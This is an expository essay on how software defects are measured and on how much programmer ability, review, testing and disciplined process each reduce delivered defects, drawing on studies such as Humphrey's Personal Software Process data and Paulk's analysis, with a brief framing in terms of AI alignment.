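# Developer ability, software defects and the prospects of AI alignment

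## The question, and how software reliability is measured

A software defect, or bug, is anything in a program or its specification (the statement of what the program must do) that somebody has to correct. Developers introduce defects by mistake, mostly without noticing. They then spend much of a project looking for them by rereading their code, asking colleagues to read it, and running tests, but they still miss some.

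Able programmers seem to make fewer mistakes than others, but even experienced developers put in 100 or more defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). *Sweet Predictability* (2005), an article by Watts Humphrey of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute for the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, gives this figure from data on several thousand programs. Most of these defects never reach a user. But organisations on the top level of the institute's Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale for how orderly a software group's methods are, still delivered about one defect per KLOC, or 1,000 in a million-line program. Organisations on the bottom level delivered 7.5 per KLOC. These figures are two decades old, and the scale rates methods rather than people, so they do not settle how many defects a team picked purely for brilliance would deliver.

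Experienced people also don't reliably know when they have made mistakes. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) cite an experiment in which 44% of 27 spreadsheets by experienced spreadsheet developers contained non-trivial defects, though the developers were confident that their work was accurate.

Software defects have three possible explanations, which can all be true together. The first is ability. Defects come from people's mistakes, so better people would leave fewer of them. The second is process and time. On this view, everybody makes mistakes at some appreciable rate, and what reaches the user depends on how systematically a team looks for them and how long it can keep looking. The third is size and complexity. A large enough program offers so many chances to go wrong that even a very low error rate leaves some defects behind. *An Empirical Study of Process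 Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) found that program size, programmer ability and disciplined processes each had a significant effect. It is still unclear how much each contributes, and whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another.

The question also matters for AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Learning to get things right first time*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that developers may have only one chance to give an AI good values, and proposes that programmers practise for such tasks by writing bug-free code without testing it. A commenter with long experience in the industry replied that nobody can write bug-free code of any complexity, because nobody can write bug-free requirements. Another reported cutting their own bug rate "pretty dramatically" in about six months of moderate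 effort. If ability and care can push defects close to zero, finding or producing abler researchers looks like a promising way to make alignment succeed, at least to the extent that alignment resembles programming.

### Errors, defects and failures

The engineering association IEEE (2010), in its standard for classifying software anomalies, distinguishes errors, defects and failures, which people often confuse in everyday speech. An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result. A defect is an imperfection in a piece of work that makes it fall short of its requirements or specification, so that it needs repair or replacement. A failure is an event in which the system does not perform a required function within specified limits.

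Suppose a programmer writing a hotel booking system forgets about leap years. The forgetting is the error, and the resulting code, which leaves out 29 February, is the defect. The defect has no effect for up to four years, until the system rejects a booking for that date, which is a failure. If the hotel closes every February, the defect remains but never causes a failure.

IEEE uses "fault" only for a defect found while the program is running, but many researchers use "fault", "bug" and "defect" interchangeably.

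The most common measure is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) at a stated point such as release. Pankaj Jalote's *Software Project Management in Practice* describes density in the delivered product as the de facto industry standard for quality. The choice of point matters a great deal. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) covers a project of 22,444 lines in which in-house testers found 110 defects and users reported two more after release. That makes 4.90 defects per KLOC in testing and 0.089 after release, a 55-fold difference for the same program. The paper compares both numbers with an average of 5.9 for Java projects, but the comparison supports few conclusions because the earlier survey that produced the average was inconsistent about which stage it described.

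Defect density depends on two other quantities. The injection rate is the number of defects developers introduce per KLOC, including any later removed. Humphrey's figure of 100 is an injection rate, and programmers typically find about half of those defects while compiling, when a tool translates the code into a form the machine can run. Removal efficiency is the share of the defects present that a review, test or other check finds and removes. Humphrey calls this "yield" and gives the example of a product that had 19 defects when a test began. Developers added one more during the test and found seven, so the yield was 7 out of 20, or 35%.

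In practice, unlike in that example, nobody knows the true number of defects, so it has to be estimated from those found later. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) adds the defects that developers found before release to those that users reported in the first 90 days after it. If developers found 90 and users reported 10, efficiency was 90%. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group stops counting after 30 days, which gives users less time to report defects and so raises the measured efficiency. By Jones's method, the 22,444-line project scores 110 out of 112, or 98%, provided that its users had time to find the remaining defects.

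### Why few defects can still mean many failures

Software reliability is measured by counting failures, the times running software does the wrong thing, per hour or per use. IEEE's dictionary of software measures accordingly classes defect density as a measure of code, and failure rate and mean time to failure as measures of operation.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the link between the two. Assume that any one input can set off at most one defect. Then the probability that a program fails on a randomly chosen input is the sum, over all its defects, of the probability that the input sets off that defect:

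P(failure) = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …

Density counts the terms in this sum and ignores their size. A program with one defect that causes a failure in one use in a hundred fails a hundred times as often as a program with a hundred defects that each cause a failure in one use in a million. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) gives the example of ten defects that users can reach only through an obscure configuration menu, which threaten fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen. Real defects do differ this much. Boehm and Basili report that in nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime.

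A defect count also depends partly on how hard people looked. *Software Metrics and Risk* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) plots the faults developers found in modules of a very large system before release against those that turned up afterwards. Modules with many faults before release tended to show very few later, and the ones that gave the most trouble in use had shown none beforehand, so using the early counts to identify the bad modules would have picked out the wrong ones.

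Fenton and Neil attribute the high early counts in some modules to heavy testing. Use also affects the count, since a module that nobody runs will reveal no faults, however many it contains. The testing explanation is plausible, but *New Directions*, which also offers it, concedes that its case study had no data on testing effort. A low density may therefore come from good programmers, lazy testers or a shortage of users, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of 19 developers in one organisation, counts only reported defects that reached testing or later. It warns that its densities will look low beside benchmarks that count everything, and uses them only to compare the same team before and after a change.

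### Counting what gets through

With these terms, the number of defects that a program contains at release is a matter of accounting:

**defects at release = size × injection rate × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)**

Here r₁ to rₙ are the removal efficiencies of the n checks. Size times injection rate gives the number of defects that developers introduce. Each check lets through a fraction 1 − r of the defects that reach it, so the fractions multiply.

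Researchers have used a formula of this form for a long time. *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, 2009) describes the version in COQUALMO, a model for predicting the defects left in a finished program. COQUALMO treats software as a tank, with some pipes that let defects in and others that drain them out. It does the calculation separately for defects in requirements, design and code, with three drains (automated analysis, peer review and testing), and multiplies the result by a calibration factor from past projects. Its removal efficiencies are experts' informed estimates, collected in two rounds of polling, rather than measurements.

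For example, a 50 KLOC program with an injection rate of 100 defects per KLOC would start with 5,000 defects. Four checks that each remove half of the remaining defects would reduce that to 2,500, 1,250, 625 and finally about 312. The table shows what happens when these values change.

| Case | Defects at release | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 KLOC, 100 injected per KLOC, four checks at 50% | 312 | 6.2 |
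| Same, but 50 injected per KLOC | 156 | 3.1 |
| Same as the top row, but four checks at 70% | 40 | 0.8 |
| 40 KLOC, 50 injected per KLOC, four checks at 60% | 51 | 1.3 |

Raising the share of defects each check catches from 50% to 70% does far more than halving the injection rate, because each of the four checks then misses 30% of the defects that reach it instead of 50%. To get down to 40 defects through careful programming alone, with the checks still at 50%, developers would have to inject about 13 defects per KLOC instead of 100. Halving the size of the program would have the same effect as halving the injection rate.

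Ability can affect every term in this arithmetic, so the result does not show that process matters more than ability. The arithmetic also leaves out how hard it is to raise four checks to 70%. *Development and Application of New Quality Model for Software Projects* (Karnavel and Dillibabu, 2014) describes how COQUALMO uses staff attributes to estimate the defects introduced and ratings of the organisation's checks to estimate the defects removed. In real projects, ability affects removal too, because a reviewer has to understand code to see what is wrong with it, and a tester has to think of the case that breaks it. A good designer may also solve the same problem with less code. The bottom row of the table describes a team with a moderate advantage everywhere: a fifth less code, half the injection rate and checks at 60%. It ships 51 defects, while the ordinary team ships 312. A team of average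 programmers with strict reviews and plenty of time might also ship 51, so finding out which explanation is right requires measuring the terms separately as well as counting defects at release.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula leaves out the defects that developers create while repairing others. Jones assumes, for a typical project, that 7% of repairs do this. A check that finds half the defects then leaves 53.5% of the previous number instead of 50%, and after four checks the 312 becomes about 410. (Jones's own worked table mostly subtracts these bad fixes where it should add them, so its total of 613 delivered defects is too low.)

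A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every check removes a constant share of the defects that reach it, as though all defects were equally hard to find. Suppose that half of the 5,000 defects are easy, so that each review pass catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each pass catches only 10%. The first pass removes 2,500, as before. But 2,250 of the remaining 2,500 are hard, so the second pass catches only 450, or 18%. After four passes about 1,640 defects are left, more than five times as many as the formula predicts.

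Littlewood and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the miss rate varies from one defect to another, the share of defects that survives two passes of the same check equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate. Repeated passes therefore always leave more defects than the constant-share calculation predicts, unless every defect is equally hard to find, which is unrealistic.

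They illustrated the result with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Computer science students looked for the faults, 27 by reading the code and 36 by testing. Those who read the code missed 42.6% of the faults on average. If every fault were equally likely to be missed, two independent readings would miss 18.1% of them, but the miss rates for the individual faults imply 24.4%. The sample was small and the percentages would surely differ elsewhere, but the direction of the difference follows from the proof.

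Combining different kinds of checks can reverse the effect. Testers missed 48.3% of the faults, more than readers did, but they tended to miss different ones. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed one particular fault. A reading followed by a test would miss 18.9% of the faults, less than two readings would miss and less than the 20.6% obtained by multiplying the two methods' average miss rates.

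## How much programmers differ in speed and in errors

Ability enters the accounting formula most directly through the injection rate, but most measurements of programmers are of speed. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) pooled experiments from many research groups, and working time was the only measure common to all the experiments. Speed still matters for defects, because a programmer who finishes early has time left to look for mistakes. Whether fast programmers also make fewer mistakes has to be checked separately.

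### Speed

The best-known figure for how much programmers differ is 28 to 1. In 1966, researchers at the System Development Corporation tested whether programmers worked better at a time-shared terminal, which gave results straight away, or on a batch system with a two-hour wait. They had twelve experienced programmers write and debug two programs, one that evaluated algebraic expressions and one that found the way through a maze. The differences between people were more striking than the difference between systems. On the algebra program, the slowest person spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6. Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported the ratio in a widely read journal in 1968, without the raw data, and other writers have repeated it since.

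The two programmers had worked under very different conditions. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, went back to the raw data and found that the slow one had written in machine language on the batch system, while the fast one had used a high-level language at a terminal. Among the eight programmers who already knew the high-level language, Dickey found a range of about 5 to 1, most of it due to one programmer with three years' experience.

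Prechelt made milder corrections to the same data. Separating the two systems lowered the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the people who wrote in machine language lowered it to 9.5 to 1. Steve McConnell, who runs a company called Construx that sells a course on "10x" software development, defends the tenfold claim in Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*. He accepts that the original study had flaws but holds that a difference of more than 10 to 1 remains after correcting for them. The study had only twelve people, so the ratio depends on which one or two a researcher leaves out.

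Comparing the best person with the worst is a poor measure because the ratio grows with the size of the group. Prechelt therefore split each group into a faster and a slower half and compared the middle person of each. Across 61 tasks and 614 people, the typical slow person took about twice as long as the typical fast one, and somewhat more than twice as long on tasks that involved writing a program. The twelve programmers of 1966 had ratios between 2.4 and 7.2 on this measure, so they were an unusually mixed group. Prechelt's data also have weaknesses, since many of the subjects were students and, in most of the experiments, some people saved time by handing in worse work.

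In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen (2023) compared developers' productivity on 21 tasks from four data sets, counting only solutions of acceptable quality. Working professionals did most of the tasks. On average, the top half of the developers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, so they would produce about 70% of the output in the same hours. A developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th. In one data set, the researchers had chosen all 16 developers for their high client ratings and their performance on a trial task, and the top half were still 2.82 times as productive as the bottom half.

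Some of this difference is luck. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) used records from a course in the Personal Software Process, Humphrey's method for teaching developers to record their own time, program size and defects. The 494 participants, most of them professionals, all wrote the same ten programs in C, each of which took a few hours. On one program the slowest person took 55 times as long as the fastest, a larger gap than any in the 1966 experiment. But different people were slow on different programs. 482 participants beat the average time on at least one program, and 415 took longer than average on at least one. When Nichols ranked everyone by time on each program, the gap between a person's best and worst ranks averaged 249 places.

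Nichols concluded that about half of the variation in effort was within individual programmers and half was between them. If so, a manager who picks the best programmer from one or two tasks is mostly rewarding a good day. Even with ten tasks, Nichols could be confident only that the top 5% of participants belonged in the top 20%. The early studies behind the tenfold claim timed people on too few tasks to separate the two kinds of variation, so they counted bad days as lack of ability.

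Jørgensen puts the share within individuals lower, at 37%. One of Jørgensen's four data sets is Nichols's own 494 people, so this isn't independent evidence, and the difference must come from the method. Jørgensen used logarithms, which give less weight to a few extremely slow results, and that probably explains most of the difference. The share was almost the same, 36%, in a separate group of 20 Norwegian professionals.

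Jørgensen's figures also allow a rough estimate of how large the lasting differences are. On the logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, the variance between the 494 people was 0.22 and the variance within them was 0.13. Suppose that lasting speed follows a bell curve on this scale. Then:

- a programmer at the 90th percentile is about 3.3 times as fast as one at the 10th, compared with an observed gap of about 4.5 on a single task;
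- a tenfold gap separates the fastest one in 140 from the slowest one in 140;
- a programmer ten times as fast as the typical one is about one in two million.

The last figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, and the tasks were routine, so it can't show that no such people exist. Still, a company with a few hundred programmers could easily employ two who differ tenfold without employing anyone ten times as good as the rest. Much of the dispute over the tenfold programmer comes from confusing these two comparisons.

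Whether the long tail consists of very good or very bad programmers also depends on the unit of measurement. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours to do the same job, the slowest stands out when measured in hours, because he is four hours from the middle and the fastest is only two. In jobs per hour, they score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the fastest stands out. Nichols measured hours and found that a few very poor performances produced most of the range. Jørgensen used largely the same records but measured output per hour, and found a long tail of very productive people. Jørgensen advises that a client who needs one fixed job done should worry most about avoiding slow developers, while an employer hiring someone for years gains more from finding fast ones.

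### People who never finish

The ratios so far provide little information about people who fail to solve the problem. McConnell points out that in several of the published studies, about 10% of the subjects never completed the assignment, and the researchers dropped them from the results. An employer can't ignore such people, because somebody else has to do their work. McConnell suspects that some of them set their projects back, which is plausible but doesn't follow from failing one experimental task.

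The effect can be much larger when the problem is hard. In one of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 hired professionals attempted the same five tasks. On the first task, 96 produced an acceptable solution, but only 15 did on the fifth and hardest. Among those 15, the top half were 1.18 times as productive as the bottom half, the smallest gap in the study. Comparing only their speeds would understate how much ability mattered for this task, because it leaves out the 85 programmers who failed.

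This is probably the best argument for the importance of exceptional people, and Nichols accepts a version of it. In an interview on the Changelog podcast episode *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols said that a rare developer might solve a very difficult problem that a normal one can't, and that the advice to hire capable people and stop searching for stars applies to building ordinary software. McConnell repeats a second-hand story, without being sure it is true, that Boeing in the 1980s took most of an 80-person team off a critical project and brought in one man, who finished the code on time.

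Programmers may differ more in everyday work than in experiments, though there is less evidence from everyday work. Jørgensen describes a study by Bryan (2012) that followed almost 200 programmers on one company's application for 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%. Part of this gap reflects differences in how much time people spent on the application, since not everyone worked on it full time.

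### Errors

The main source for injection rates is the same course. Humphrey (2009), in *The Watts New? Collection*, gives averages for 810 industrial developers who together wrote more than 8,000 programs. The first two columns of the table below are Humphrey's. The other three apply the formula from the previous section to a million-line program with no checks, with four checks that each remove 50% of the remaining defects, and with four that each remove 70%.

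| Developers | Defects injected per KLOC | In a million lines | After four checks at 50% | After four checks at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 810 | 120.8 | 120,800 | 7,550 | 978 |
| Best quarter | 61.9 | 61,900 | 3,869 | 501 |
| Best tenth | 28.9 | 28,900 | 1,806 | 234 |
| Best hundredth | 11.2 | 11,200 | 700 | 91 |

According to these figures, programmers differ far more in errors than in speed. The best 1% of developers introduced about one eleventh as many defects per line as the average developer, while hardly anyone in the speed studies was ten times as fast as the average. If the table is right, a team of only these developers would begin testing with far fewer defects per line than an average team.

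The best hundredth of developers would still have 11,200 defects to find. With four checks that each catch half of the defects that reach them, they would ship 700. Average developers could match that by raising the catch rate of each check from 50% to about 72%. So in this calculation, an extraordinary advantage in ability reduces shipped defects about as much as a large but conceivable improvement in checking. If the best hundredth also had the better checks, they would ship 91 defects, or about one for every 11,000 lines. That is excellent by industry standards, but any one of the 91 could be serious.

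The calculation assumes that people would make mistakes at the same rate in a million-line system as they did on the course, which is doubtful. Rod Chapman, who took the course and later taught it, noted in a 2021 mailing-list message that the data come from individuals writing fairly small programs, so they don't include any effects of scale or teamwork. A programmer on a large system can write a sensible function that is wrong because of something a colleague did elsewhere, which couldn't happen to anyone on the course.

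Derek Jones (not the Jones whose figures on removal efficiency appear in the previous section) made a more basic objection in an exchange with Martyn Thomas on the same mailing list. Jones, who had analysed other data that grew out of Humphrey's work at Carnegie Mellon, argued that Humphrey's column should be headed "detected defects" and that the figures mean little without a record of how much effort people put into looking for defects.

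Jones is right about the heading, but the course did require some minimum effort, as *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) describes. Each program had to compile and pass a set of required tests, so participants couldn't just stop looking for mistakes. Participants logged the corrections they made after declaring a stage complete, and instructors reviewed the logs and compared them with those of other participants. An earlier study of ten developers' records had found errors in about 5% of the data, mostly in the arithmetic. But reviewers can't spot a mistake that someone corrected without logging it.

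That matters most for the best hundredth, which is only about eight people. The course programs were roughly 100 to 200 lines each, so a developer who wrote ten of them produced 1,000 to 2,000 lines. At 11.2 defects per KLOC, they logged about 11 to 22 defects in the entire course, and forgetting to record a handful would change the rate considerably. Humphrey also selected these people by their results, so the group is bound to include some who were lucky or kept careless records. Nichols's analysis showed how much the same person's speed varies from task to task. Humphrey's table doesn't separate lasting differences from chance in the same way, and the true gap between the best and the average is probably smaller than eleven to one.

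The definition of a defect also affects the figures. Humphrey recorded every slip he made during a large typing job and counted 1.74 per thousand keystrokes. At 17 keystrokes to a line of code, that is about 29.5 defects per KLOC from typing alone, slightly more than the best tenth of developers logged from all causes. Some developers may type more accurately, but the course counted only mistakes that survived to the end of a stage, so a developer who reread each line immediately after writing it would also have logged fewer. A low injection rate may therefore partly reflect a habit of checking, which can be taught. Humphrey thought that developers who recorded and analysed their own defects were likely to cut their injection rate by about half.

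Modern tools would also change the totals. The instructors told participants to turn off live syntax checking in their editors so that there would be as many defects as possible to find later. Today, an editor would underline many of those mistakes within a second, and the programmer would never count them.

The recorded defect rates are lower bounds, because missed and unrecorded defects can only push the true rates up. Even the developers with the best records therefore made at least 11 mistakes per KLOC, by the course's broad definition, on small and fully specified problems. Many of these mistakes were surely trivial, but nobody should expect a team of such developers to write a large program without defects. The estimate of how far they surpass their colleagues is much less reliable than the finding that they make mistakes.

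### Whether fast programmers make fewer mistakes

Shrikanth and colleagues found that fast programmers did not tend to make more or fewer errors than slow ones. They studied 1,356 developers who had completed the ten course tasks in one of five programming languages. For each task and language, they calculated the correlation between the number of lines a developer wrote per hour and the number of coding defects. The correlations centred on zero. This suggests that no single talent makes some people both fast and accurate, so a company that hires for speed, which is easier to measure, should not expect to get accuracy as well.

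Measuring speed in lines per hour favors wordy programmers, and someone who takes 200 lines to do what a colleague does in 100 also has twice as many chances to make a mistake. This would tend to make fast programmers look more error-prone than they are, so the study could have missed a modest link between speed and accuracy, though a strong one seems unlikely.

Developers who introduced more defects during design and coding also tended to have more left to remove in testing, with a typical correlation of about 0.6. As the accounting formula predicts, their own reviews and compiling evidently didn't cancel out the difference.

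The same people did worse or better depending on what was measured, so "ability" here has to mean ability at something in particular. A team that wants fewer defects would learn more from candidates' error records than from how quickly they finish a coding test.

### Years of experience

Years of experience, which employers often use when they can't measure ability, was almost useless for predicting defects in the course data. Shrikanth and colleagues compared developers who had at least three years' experience with those who had less and found no significant difference in defects or speed across all the tasks. Within individual languages, the experienced group was faster in Java and C++ but did not introduce fewer defects in any of the five languages. In C# and Visual Basic, the less experienced developers introduced fewer.

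Jørgensen found a weak tendency for more experienced developers to be less productive. The correlation was −0.27 among the 494 C programmers and −0.22 among the 20 Norwegians, though the second result could easily be chance in so small a group.

Several explanations are more plausible than programming making people worse at programming. In the Changelog interview, Nichols suggested that companies promote their best programmers into management, so the people still programming after 20 years are no longer a fair sample of those who started. Newer recruits may also have had better training, because university courses expanded during the period. Some of the slower participants were managers or process specialists who hadn't programmed for a while, so their experience, counted as years since a first job, would include years spent on other work.

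Shrikanth and colleagues suspect that normal work seldom provides the conditions for deliberate practice, in which people work on particular weaknesses and learn quickly whether they have improved. A defect may go unnoticed for months, and often someone other than the programmer who wrote it fixes it. That programmer can then repeat the mistake for years without finding out.

The course may also have been poorly suited to showing the benefits of experience, because the tasks took only an afternoon and the instructors supplied the formulas and test cases. Veterans had no chance to use their knowledge of which designs become unmanageable after five years, or which customer requests are likely to change. So these results show that years of experience are a poor measure of skill at writing small programs correctly, but they don't show how much experience helps with the decisions that shape a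 large program.

Records from real projects avoid the artificial tasks, but they make it hard to separate a programmer's skill from the difficulty of the work. In 2010, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell studied 107 programmers over 16 releases of a system with 1.4 million lines of code. They measured what share of the files each programmer had changed turned out to be faulty in the next release. The shares varied widely between programmers, and also between releases for the same programmer. There was some consistency, but knowing who had changed a file added little to predictions based on the file's size and history. This may be because managers give the hardest files to their best people. An excellent programmer who always works on the most fragile part of a system will have a bad record, and nobody could tell that person from a careless one using the bug database alone.

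### Two exceptional programmers working alone

Two famous cases give some idea of what the very best programmers achieve when they have full control of a program and as much time as they want, which averages can't show.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s, when the dominant mail server, Sendmail, had a long history of security holes. In March 1997 he promised $500 to whoever first published a security hole in the current version of qmail that others could verify, excluding attacks that merely overload a server. Ten years later he wrote that nobody had found one, and raised the sum to $1,000. He gave much of the credit to design. Besides trying to make fewer mistakes per line, he had written less code and arranged the program so that bugs in most of it could do little damage.

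In 2005, however, the security researcher Georgi Guninski had already shown that on 64-bit machines with very large amounts of memory, some of qmail's calculations of array sizes could overflow, which might let an attacker take control. Bernstein rejected the claim, saying that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each process that receives mail. That was a reasonable description of how people ran those processes, and he left the code unchanged. In 2020 the security company Qualys found the same defects during an audit and noticed that they also affected the part of qmail that delivers messages to local users, which standard installations run without a memory limit. Qualys built a working remote attack on the default configuration of the qmail package for Debian, a widely used form of Linux.

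The record is still impressive, because a widely used program exposed to the open internet went some 15 years between the report of its most serious known weakness and a practical demonstration of it. But the weakness came from an assumption about the conditions in which qmail would run, which its author had considered and judged safe. More careful typing or a better knowledge of the language would not have prevented it. The judgement was right about the process that Guninski had discussed but wrong about another, and machines with that much memory had become common in the meantime.

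Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX is the better documented case, because Knuth kept a log of mistakes. Knuth is among the most admired computer scientists of the past century and wrote TeX largely single-handed, with no commercial deadline. The log, published in 1989 as *The Errors of TeX*, has more than 850 entries and covers ten years, beginning with the first debugging in 1978. Knuth sorted the entries into 15 categories. Some are for improvements, such as making the program faster or easier to move to other machines, which are not defects in the sense used here. Others cover blunders, faulty algorithms, forgotten functions, typing errors and combinations of circumstances that Knuth hadn't foreseen.

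Knuth also paid people who found errors, doubling the reward every year until it reached $327.68, and stopped adding features so that the program could become stable. Few complex programs have had such a skilled author, so many expert readers and so long to mature, and TeX has a reputation for being almost free of defects. Knuth still released another round of corrections in 2021, more than 40 years after the first entry in the log.

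## What review, testing and disciplined process add to ability

Knuth supplemented his ability with process by logging his mistakes and paying strangers to find the ones he had missed. Commercial teams have less time, so they usually put each program through a series of checks before release. In the accounting formula, each check lets through a fraction of the defects that reach it. Researchers can measure those fractions at least roughly, but it is harder to find out whether able developers need the checks as much as everyone else.

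### What each check catches

Steve McConnell collected typical figures for defect removal in the 2004 edition of *Code Complete*, a handbook for programmers. The table gives his most common value for each of four checks, with his range in brackets.

| Check | What happens | Share of defects removed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own review | The author rereads the code | 40% (20–60%) | Misunderstandings the author still has |
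| Inspection | Several colleagues read the code, then meet to discuss it | 60% (45–70%) | Conflicts with code that nobody in the room is reading |
| Unit test | The programmer runs one small piece with chosen inputs | 30% (15–50%) | Cases the programmer never thought of |
| System test | Testers run the whole program | 40% (25–55%) | Rare combinations of inputs and timing |

A team that used all four, with each removing its typical share, would remove about 90% of its defects. If developers had introduced 100 defects per KLOC, 10 would remain, or 25 without the inspection.

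These figures are rough. McConnell took most of them from Capers Jones, who uses the 90-day count. Jones's data come largely from companies that hired him as a consultant, and outsiders can't inspect the records. Companies that count defects carefully enough to supply such data are probably better organised than most. The published shares are also too high because they leave out defects that nobody found.

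Paulk's dissertation has better evidence on how well programmers review their own work, because participants in the Personal Software Process course logged where each defect arose and where they found it. From the seventh of the ten programs onwards, they had to review their own designs and code before compiling. Their code reviews caught 42–44% of the known defects when they read faster than the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour, and 52–55% when they kept to it. For design reviews the figures were 48–50% and 57–67%, although the difference was statistically significant only among people programming in C. Most participants read too fast, even though the course taught a disciplined process. Results also varied widely, with many code reviews finding every known defect and many others finding none.

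Ability made little difference to the share of defects that people caught in review. Those with poor records on the early programs did slightly worse at reviewing designs in C, but Paulk found no significant link for designs in C++ or for code in either language. This suggests that good programmers end up with fewer defects mainly because they introduce fewer. That may not hold when they review a colleague's work in a large system, where understanding the code is a bigger part of the job.

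Inspections bring in people who don't share the author's assumptions. Michael Fagan of IBM set out the standard rules in 1976. Four people each prepare at about 100 lines of code an hour, then go through the code together at about 125 lines an hour, for no more than two hours at a time. At these rates, a thousand lines take each person ten hours of preparation and eight hours of meetings, or 72 hours for the group. A million lines would take about 40 person-years, not counting the time to fix the defects found.

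A small pilot project in Paulk's data suggests that a team catches many defects that programmers miss in their own work. Five programmers first reviewed their own designs and then inspected them as a team. Their own reviews caught between 0% and 21% of the known defects, depending on the programmer, and the team then caught between 60% and 86% of those that remained. The team did better even though it read too fast every time, while nearly all the programmers had reviewed their own designs at the recommended speed. The figures cover only 11 modules, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

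The rules for inspection have weaker support than inspection itself. Paulk also analysed 162 code inspections at an organisation at the top level of the Capability Maturity Model, which maintained a system that had to be highly reliable. Fast inspections caught 72% of the defects and those at the recommended speed caught 61%, but the difference could be due to chance, or people may have hurried through easier code. Groups of six caught 78% and groups of four caught 57%, which could also be due to chance.

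Unit tests have a different weakness, because the programmer who wrote the code usually also chooses the test cases. A programmer who forgot about leap years will probably forget to test 29 February. Tests also show only that something went wrong, so the programmer still has to find the cause. Course participants spent an average of 23 minutes removing each defect they found in testing, compared with 4 minutes for each one the compiler found. Compilers catch simpler mistakes, which explains some of the difference.

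A system test can expose conflicts between pieces that work on their own, but nobody can run a large program in every state it might reach. NASA called off the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle, in April 1981, because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main ones. John Garman, a NASA software engineer, later explained that a small timing error created about a 1 in 67 chance of this failure each time the crew first switched the computers on. An error that rare is easy to miss, and years of testing had missed it, but it was still much too common for a vehicle that carries people.

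The four checks do little to catch a wrong requirement. Reviewers check the code, and testers check its output, against the same belief about what the program should do. If that belief is wrong, a program that matches it still passes.

### How much discipline helped strong and weak programmers

Paulk had been one of the main authors of the Capability Maturity Model, so he had some stake in showing that process matters. He had two sets of course records, one covering 298 people between 1993 and 1996 and the other covering 1,345 people between 1994 and 2001. After he removed inconsistent entries, about 2,000 programs remained in the first set and 9,934 in the second.

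The course suits the question because it changes people's methods in stages while they go on writing small programs. At first they use their usual methods and only record what they do. Next they add estimates of program size and written test reports, then reviews and design templates, and finally a way of building a larger program in cycles. Paulk measured quality by the number of defects per KLOC that participants found in testing, after any reviews and compiling. A lower figure means fewer defects survived the earlier steps. In the larger set, the average fell from 51.6 at the first stage to 30.3, 18.0 and 11.4 at the later ones.

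More than half of that fall came before anyone had to do a review. Estimating a program's size doesn't find bugs, so something else must have helped. People may have become more careful because they had to write down every mistake, or got used to the course. The third program also seems to have been unusually hard, which would have raised the average for the first stage. Paulk concedes that people may have improved partly because they knew someone was watching. There was no comparison group, so the records can't separate these causes.

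He measured ability by each person's average on the same scale over the first three programs, before the reviews began. He then compared the best and worst quarters on the first and last programs. The top half of the table gives the observed averages, and the bottom half gives estimates from a statistical model that fits a separate trend line to each person's ten programs.

| Defects per KLOC in testing | Best quarter, first to last program | Improvement | Worst quarter, first to last program | Improvement |
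|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, smaller set | 9.0 to 3.5 | 2.6 times | 59.3 to 17.1 | 3.5 times |
| Observed, larger set | 13.8 to 6.6 | 2.1 times | 78.5 to 15.6 | 5.0 times |
| Fitted lines, C | 16.4 to 4.0 | 4.1 times | 66.8 to 12.4 | 5.4 times |
| Fitted lines, C++ | 14.4 to 3.1 | 4.6 times | 39.8 to 11.1 | 3.6 times |

The observed averages suggest that discipline partly replaces ability, because weak programmers gained more and the gap narrowed. But part of the difference in improvement between the best and worst quarters would have appeared even if the course had taught nothing, because the first program both helped decide who went into which quarter and served as the starting point for measuring improvement. Somebody who had an unlucky first program was likely to land in the worst quarter and then appear to improve a lot, while a lucky first program had the opposite effect.

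The fitted lines use all ten programs, so one lucky result counts for less. On this analysis both groups improved about fourfold or fivefold, and Paulk notes that the difference in improvement between them "essentially disappeared". The worst quarter improved more in C, and the best quarter improved more in C++. If this is right, discipline reduces everyone's defects by a similar factor and leaves the ratio between strong and weak programmers roughly unchanged.

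The model is somewhat biased towards that answer because it assumes that each person's defects fall by a constant percentage from one program to the next. It also pulls unusual individuals towards the average trend, which makes people's gains look more alike than they were. The truth probably lies between the two halves of the table. Still, the accounting formula also predicts that the two effects multiply if ability mostly affects how many defects people put in and discipline mostly affects the share they remove.

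The practical result for a manager is much the same on either reading. By the end of the course, the worst quarter of programmers had about as few defects reaching the tests as the best quarter had at the beginning. They had somewhat more by the observed averages and slightly fewer by the fitted lines. A team could use discipline to make up for a large shortage of ability. But it couldn't match an equally disciplined team of better programmers, who still had about a third as many defects.

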